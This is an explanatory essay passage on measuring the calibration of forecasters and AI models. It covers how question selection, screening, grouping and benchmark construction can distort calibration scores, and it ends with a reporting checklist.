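It can't help with questions that the test doesn't contain. Suppose 15% of the pharmacists' questions are about doses for children, and the test has none. The hospital can then give only a range for the model's overall overconfidence. If the model's overconfidence is −2 points on everything else and could be anywhere from −20 to +60 on children's doses, the overall figure is between −4.7 and +7.3.

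A less obvious failure occurs when the groups depend on the model's own errors. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence, and an analyst labels a question "hard" if the model got it wrong. Overconfidence is then 80 points on the hard questions and −20 on the easy ones, whatever the model's overall accuracy. If the analyst assumes that 20% of the population is hard, the formula gives zero. If he assumes 30%, it gives 10 points. Because the stated confidence is fixed, the result depends only on his guess at the model's error rate.

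Estimating difficulty from other models' errors is safer but still carries risk. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of 35,550 questions from the failures of 30 models, giving more weight to failures by stronger models. It notes that changing the mix of easy and hard questions can reverse the ranking of two models. But each model's own mistakes affect the difficulty estimates, so anyone using them to measure a model's calibration should first recalculate them without that model. *EIP* also drops the 2% of questions that every model got right or every model got wrong, and a calibration test would need to restore them. LifeEval avoids these problems by taking difficulty from life tables.

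### What the ACE tournament asked

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament called ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation) for five university-based teams. The intelligence community picked the questions, more than 200 of them between 2011 and 2013, on topics from the price of crude oil to clashes between China and Japan (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). All the teams worked from the same questions (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021), so none could improve its score by choosing questions that suited it.

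The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, showed little overconfidence, and Tetlock and colleagues compare its level to that of weather forecasters. This is good evidence of how the team's forecasters do on the kind of questions intelligence officials pick, but it doesn't show how they would do on other kinds.

Tournament organisers usually try to avoid questions with nearly certain answers, because almost everyone does well on them. Tetlock and colleagues don't report how many such questions ACE left out or how that affected scores. As an illustration, suppose that 600 of 1,000 draft questions have a 2% chance of resolving "yes" and the other 400 have a 30% chance. A forecaster who gives those probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.096 on all 1,000 questions and 0.21 on the 400 uncertain ones. Screening more than doubles her score, although her forecasts are just as good.

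She still looks perfectly calibrated, but the test no longer covers rare events, so somebody who says 10% whenever the right probability is 2% would look equally good. Every model made that kind of mistake in the simulated city described in the last section, and a screened test would have missed it.

Screening can also distort measured calibration if the person doing it knows something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to 200 events, and 190 of them happen. A better-informed organiser puts 150 of these events at 98% and the other 50 at 86%, and is right about both groups. If he drops every event he put above 90%, only the 50 remain. Of those, 43 happen, so the forecaster looks overconfident by 9 percentage points.

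Near-certain forecasts still enter the scores, because ACE averaged Brier scores over time and many questions become easier as their deadlines approach. The Good Judgment Project's best methods gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, a figure that includes the last days before each question closed.

### Questions that settle quickly and questions that matter

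ACE's questions typically resolved within 12 months. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains that this allowed IARPA to check the forecasts. One question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013.

Many important decisions depend on events much further away, which are harder to predict. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that superforecasters could assign probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 80 days ahead. A calibration result for one horizon is therefore weak evidence about another. Organisers can reserve a fixed share of questions for each horizon and publish each group's results only after all its deadlines have passed. The long-range results will arrive after the models that made the forecasts are out of date, but they would still show whether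 calibration tends to get worse as the horizon lengthens.

Organisers can also replace a large, slow question with a cluster of small ones that settle sooner. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried out a method of finding such questions called conditional trees, using interviews with 24 people about the risks of advanced AI. One way to judge a small question is by how much its answer would improve a forecast of the large one:

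$$\text{value} = \sum_a P(a)\,\bigl[P(Q \mid a) - P(Q)\bigr]^2$$

Here $Q$ is the large event and $a$ runs over the possible answers to the small question. The result is the expected improvement in the Brier score for $Q$.

Suppose $Q$ has a 20% chance. One small question is equally likely to resolve either way, and its answer would move that chance to 30% or 10%, so its value is 0.010. Another has only a 5% chance of "yes", but a "yes" would raise the chance of $Q$ to 60%, so its value is 0.008. An organiser who screens out near-certain questions would exclude the second one, even though it is nearly as valuable as the first.

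Good calibration on small questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on the large one. Suppose a disaster requires five separate failures, and a forecaster correctly gives each a 70% chance. The disaster has a 17% chance if the failures are independent, but a 70% chance if they always happen together. She could be perfectly calibrated on all five questions and still give the disaster a badly wrong probability because she misjudged how the failures are connected.

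People may also answer a larger question than the one the organisers asked. One question in the tournament was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Tetlock recalls that some forecasters read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, and rejected the idea. The best superforecasters considered other ways polonium could have got there and gave higher probabilities. The answer was "yes", which didn't settle who, if anyone, had killed Arafat.

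### Producing questions in bulk

A test with several groups and horizons needs thousands of questions, more than human writers can easily supply. The workflow in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, published in October 2026, can build a question set for any past date that its news archive covers. For the first release, dated 1 July 2026, AI agents drafted 292 questions about scheduled data releases and events in the news. Of these, 254 were kept, 31 were unsuitable and 7 had no settled outcome. Experts added 33 more from an automatic search of Polymarket, for a total of 287.

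Some of the rules resemble the sampling plan. The company earnings questions cover 45 large American firms taken in a fixed order. The threshold for each is the midpoint of the company's guidance, or the previous year's figure if there is no guidance. But nobody drew the 287 questions at random from a defined list. The visible outcomes mentioned earlier came from the open web, which the agents could search when they wrote the questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather, and some of the health questions.

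The set includes only questions that resolved by mid-September, but the longest deadline was at the end of December, 184 days after the forecast date. At least one question was therefore included only because it resolved early. The release doesn't include the number of such questions, so their effect on the scores is unclear.

The base rate, meaning the share of questions that resolve "yes", varies a lot between question sets. It was 62% in the July set, 63% for the 232 written questions in an earlier run for 1 March, and only 22% for the 300 Polymarket questions in that run. Without search tools, the model GLM 5.3 had a Brier Index (higher is better) of 53.2 on the July set and 60.4 on the March Polymarket questions. The difference in base rates explains nearly all of this gap, because forecasting the set's base rate on every question would have scored about 51.5 in July and 58.4 on the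 Polymarket questions.

With search tools, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 on the July set and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread her probabilities evenly over ten bins would also have an average ECE of about 0.058 on 287 questions. GPT-6 Astra's ECE is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, though the model could still be modestly miscalibrated.

Automation doesn't prevent selection on the outcome. Hindcast, another 2026 benchmark described in the same paper, keeps only Polymarket questions where Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that later won. A model that trusted Reddit completely would do very well on this set, because it leaves out the questions Reddit got wrong.

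### Writing questions to a set difficulty

If a test has too few hard questions, someone has to write more. In August, *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write mathematics questions of a set difficulty. A question succeeds if exactly one of two other models answers it correctly. The writing model first tries four questions on the pair, receives summaries of their answers, and then writes a final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves that question three times to produce the answer key, and all three answers must agree. Pratt and colleagues call a successful question "calibrated", in a sense unrelated to stated probabilities.

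Each writer model had ten sessions with each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 solver models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best writer and succeeded in 44.9% of sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in about 37%, and two smaller models in about 26%. The weaker writers mostly wrote questions that were too easy. Even Gemini did worst when both solvers were strong, which is where benchmark designers most need new questions.

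Keeping only the successful questions would distort the calibration measurement. Exactly one of the two solvers gets each of these questions right, so their average accuracy is 50% whatever their ability. If both state 80% confidence, they will look overconfident by 30 points on average. A calibration test should therefore keep every valid question the writer produces, including those that missed the target. A separate model can then measure how hard the questions are. Pratt and colleagues did a similar check with a small model outside the target pairs and found that the stronger writers produced harder questions when the target was harder.

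### The objection that no natural population exists

The sampling plan requires a population of questions to sample from. A hospital with a log of real questions has one, but there may be none for a claim that a model is "well calibrated about the future". Anyone can invent endless questions about whether tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will exceed 20.1 degrees, 20.2 degrees and so on, and no fact about the world determines how many of them should count.

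Suppose a forecaster is overconfident by 10 points on 50 questions about elections. If somebody adds 450 temperature questions on which she is perfectly calibrated, her overconfidence across all 500 questions falls to 1 point. Both figures depend on how many questions of each kind somebody chose to write, so neither is the true one.

The usual solution is to report results separately for each group of questions and let readers choose the weights. Someone who cares only about elections can then use the election result and ignore the others. Separate results are also useful within one subject, because a single score for "forecasting AI" would hide differences between kinds of questions. Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people with excellent records at forecasting AI earned them mainly on technical progress. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of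 predictions, the technical claims held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

Reporting by group only partly resolves the objection, because somebody still has to choose the groups, and each group has its own arbitrary mix of questions. Small groups are also noisy. The July 2026 set described above has only 13 weather questions, so the share of "yes" answers has a standard error of about 13 points. And if an analyst tests 20 groups at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model will fail in about one of them on average. Fixing the groups in advance at least prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the results.

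### Question types without a track record

Grouping also makes empty groups obvious. In his November 2026 essay, Alexander lists kinds of questions to which AI's success with ordinary forecasts may not carry over.

One is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute, which is working on a new benchmark, tested these about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true, which is wasteful. If each condition has a 20% chance, getting 1,000 scored forecasts takes about 5,000 questions. Dropping the rest doesn't bias the calibration check, because each forecast is only about what happens if the condition comes true.

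Causal questions are harder still. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A forecaster could correctly predict that a Democratic win will be followed by a bad economy, even if the win does nothing to cause it. Nobody can rerun the election with a different winner to check. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing.

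Alexander hopes the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting will be similar in the game and in the real world. That may not hold, because results from the simulated worlds in the last section didn't carry over even from one game to another.

AI progress is also on the list, because top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters, whose records come mainly from geopolitics, were further off than AI experts. Superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting itself. In a survey published in February 2026 (discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually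 Said About ForecastBench*), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026.

These misses are related, however. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and forecasting itself will all be too low, so a long list of misses may come from a single error about the pace of progress. Some of the experts Alexander mentions doubt that there is a problem. Even so, a superforecaster's calibration on geopolitics is weak evidence about her calibration on AI.

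### A reporting checklist

A calibration report that includes the following would let readers check for most of the errors described so far.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The target population and the list the questions came from | Applying the score to a different kind of question |
| Every rule for keeping or dropping questions, and when somebody fixed it | Selection on the outcome |
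| For forecasts, whether all deadlines had passed | Too many early "yes" answers |
| How many questions were drawn, scored, refused and annulled | Flattering a model by leaving out awkward questions |
| Results and question counts for each group, with any weights | Over- or underconfidence that comes from the mix |
| The base rate, and the score for always stating it | Mistaking an easy base rate for skill |
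| A reliability diagram with consistency bars | Mistaking chance for miscalibration |
| The number of unrelated clusters, with clustered standard errors | Counting one event many times |
| The estimated rate of label errors | Blaming the forecaster for a faulty answer key |
| The exact method of obtaining each probability | Comparing different measures of confidence |
| The kinds of question the test left out | Claiming calibration where nobody has tested it |
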